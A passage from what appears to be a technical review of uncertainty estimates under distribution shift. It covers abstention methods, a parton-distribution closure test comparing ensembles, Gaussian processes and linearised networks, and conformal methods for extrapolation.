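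Novelty was also easy to detect in the extrapolation datasets. Every test point exceeded the largest training value of one input, so checking each input's range would have flagged all of them, while the weighted method flagged 98%. A density ratio should be more useful when every input is within its range but the combination is unusual, which these five datasets do not test.

The method can also abstain unnecessarily. On a random split of the yacht data, where there was no shift, it abstained on 31% of points because there were few calibration points. It also cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and target. On the engine and air-quality data, it answered 63% and 32% of the hard-shift points, with coverage of 0.97 and 0.95 on the points it answered. This coverage is good, but no theorem guaranteed it, because reweighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in that relation.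 Abstention is therefore useful for flagging extrapolation, but it provides no prediction and does not flag every kind of shift.

### A particle-physics test inside and outside the fitted range

Physicists face a similar problem when they infer how quarks share a proton's momentum. Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, studied one such function, the difference between up-quark and down-quark content at each fraction x of the proton's momentum. They used a closure test, which replaces the measured values with simulated ones from a known function but keeps the experiment's noise and its correlations. The 248 data points constrain the function between x = 0.07 and about 0.75, and each gives a weighted average of the function over a range of x.

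Inside this range, they compared the error of the average prediction with the model's error bars, accounting for correlations. The ratio of the error to the error bars should be around 1, and a larger value means the model is overconfident.

| Method | Ratio of error to error bar |
|---|---|
| Ensemble, same noisy data for every network | 2.84 |
| Ensemble, fresh noise added for each network | 0.74 |
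| Gaussian processes, five kernels | 0.63 to 1.15 |
| Network linearised at its random start | 9.51 |
| Network linearised after training | 0.67 |

The first ensemble was overconfident because deep ensembles leave out the variation that new data would cause. Adding fresh noise to each network's data restored that variation. The test uses one simulated dataset and only 4 to 19 independent directions of error, so it can reveal error bars that are much too small but cannot confirm that they are accurate.

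Below x = 0.07, the results depended on an assumption. To give the function a plausible shape at both ends, Elmer and colleagues multiplied the network's output by

$$x^{\alpha}(1-x)^{\beta}$$

α started at 1, and training barely changed it. From x = 0.07 down to 0.001, the factor x^α falls about 70-fold if α = 1 and about 8-fold if α = 0.5. Fits with the two values agreed where there were data but differed substantially at smaller x. Even with noise-free data, the networks' error bars missed the true function at these smaller x values. The error bars of the Gaussian processes with the same factor shrank to zero at both ends, because the factor multiplies the uncertainty as well as the prediction.

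A second test checked predictions for another experiment, HERA, whose data extend to much smaller x. Elmer and colleagues replaced the quark difference in the known HERA prediction with each method's version and measured how much the fit to simulated HERA data changed, in units of the fit statistic's normal random variation. On the first dataset, the trained networks and the Gaussian process changed the fit by less than one unit, while the network linearised at its random initialisation worsened it by 5.0 units. On the second dataset, no method changed the fit by more than 0.25 units.

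These small changes are weak evidence that the error bars at small x are right. The quark difference is only one of several contributions to the HERA prediction, and the test holds the others at their true values. The Gaussian process passed almost perfectly, although its error bars did not contain the true function at small x. On the second dataset, even the network whose ratio was 9.51 passed. The test can show that an error has little effect on a particular prediction, but not that the error bar on the function itself is right.

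### Conformal methods built for extrapolation

Lawal and colleagues argue that any guarantee about predictions outside the training range requires information that the training data don't contain, such as a physical law or a few new measurements. Two conformal methods from 2026 also add assumptions.

Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, assume that errors grow with distance in a way that the available data can reveal. Their method has four steps:

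1. Measure each input's distance from the centre of the training data, allowing for the scale and correlation of the inputs.
2. On calibration points, compare the predicted distribution with the observed value to get an error score.
3. Fit polynomial upper and lower limits to the error scores as a function of distance.
4. For a new point, widen the prediction by the average of the two limits inside the training range, and by the upper limit beyond it.

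The result is a probability box, an upper and a lower bound on the cumulative distribution of the target. With 40 training points from the cubic between −4 and 4, the box enclosed the true curve from −8 to 8. On eight real datasets, the boxes covered every test value, inside and outside the training region.

The boxes were very wide. On the naval data, boxes outside the training region were on average 242 times as wide as the range that holds the middle 90% of target values, and boxes inside the region were 235 times as wide. On the power plant data, the figures were 75 and 65. A baseline that sampled weights by variational inference already covered 89% to 100% of the values outside the training region. Chen and Ferson do not report the baseline's widths, so it is unclear whether the new boxes are more informative.

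The paper also gives no proof of coverage in the new region. The polynomial limits describe the calibration points, and extending them to larger distances is itself extrapolation. The distance score is also unreliable in gaps within the training data. If the data form two equal clusters around −5 and 5, their centre is 0, so the method treats the middle of the gap as the most familiar input.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) uses physics instead of distance to predict the stress in soft biological tissue from its deformation. Bahmani assumes that the tissue is incompressible and that its stored energy is a sum of functions, each depending on one measure of strain. Each function must be convex and never decrease, a condition closely related to mechanical stability. Networks with non-negative weights represent the slopes of these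 functions, so the slopes never decrease. The same constraint applies to each predicted quantile, and a conformal step then adjusts the band.

The conformal guarantee does not cover strains larger than those in the data, but the physical constraint still applies there if its assumptions hold for the tissue. The constraint rules out a slope that falls as the strain grows, but it allows a constant slope and sets no upper limit on the stress.
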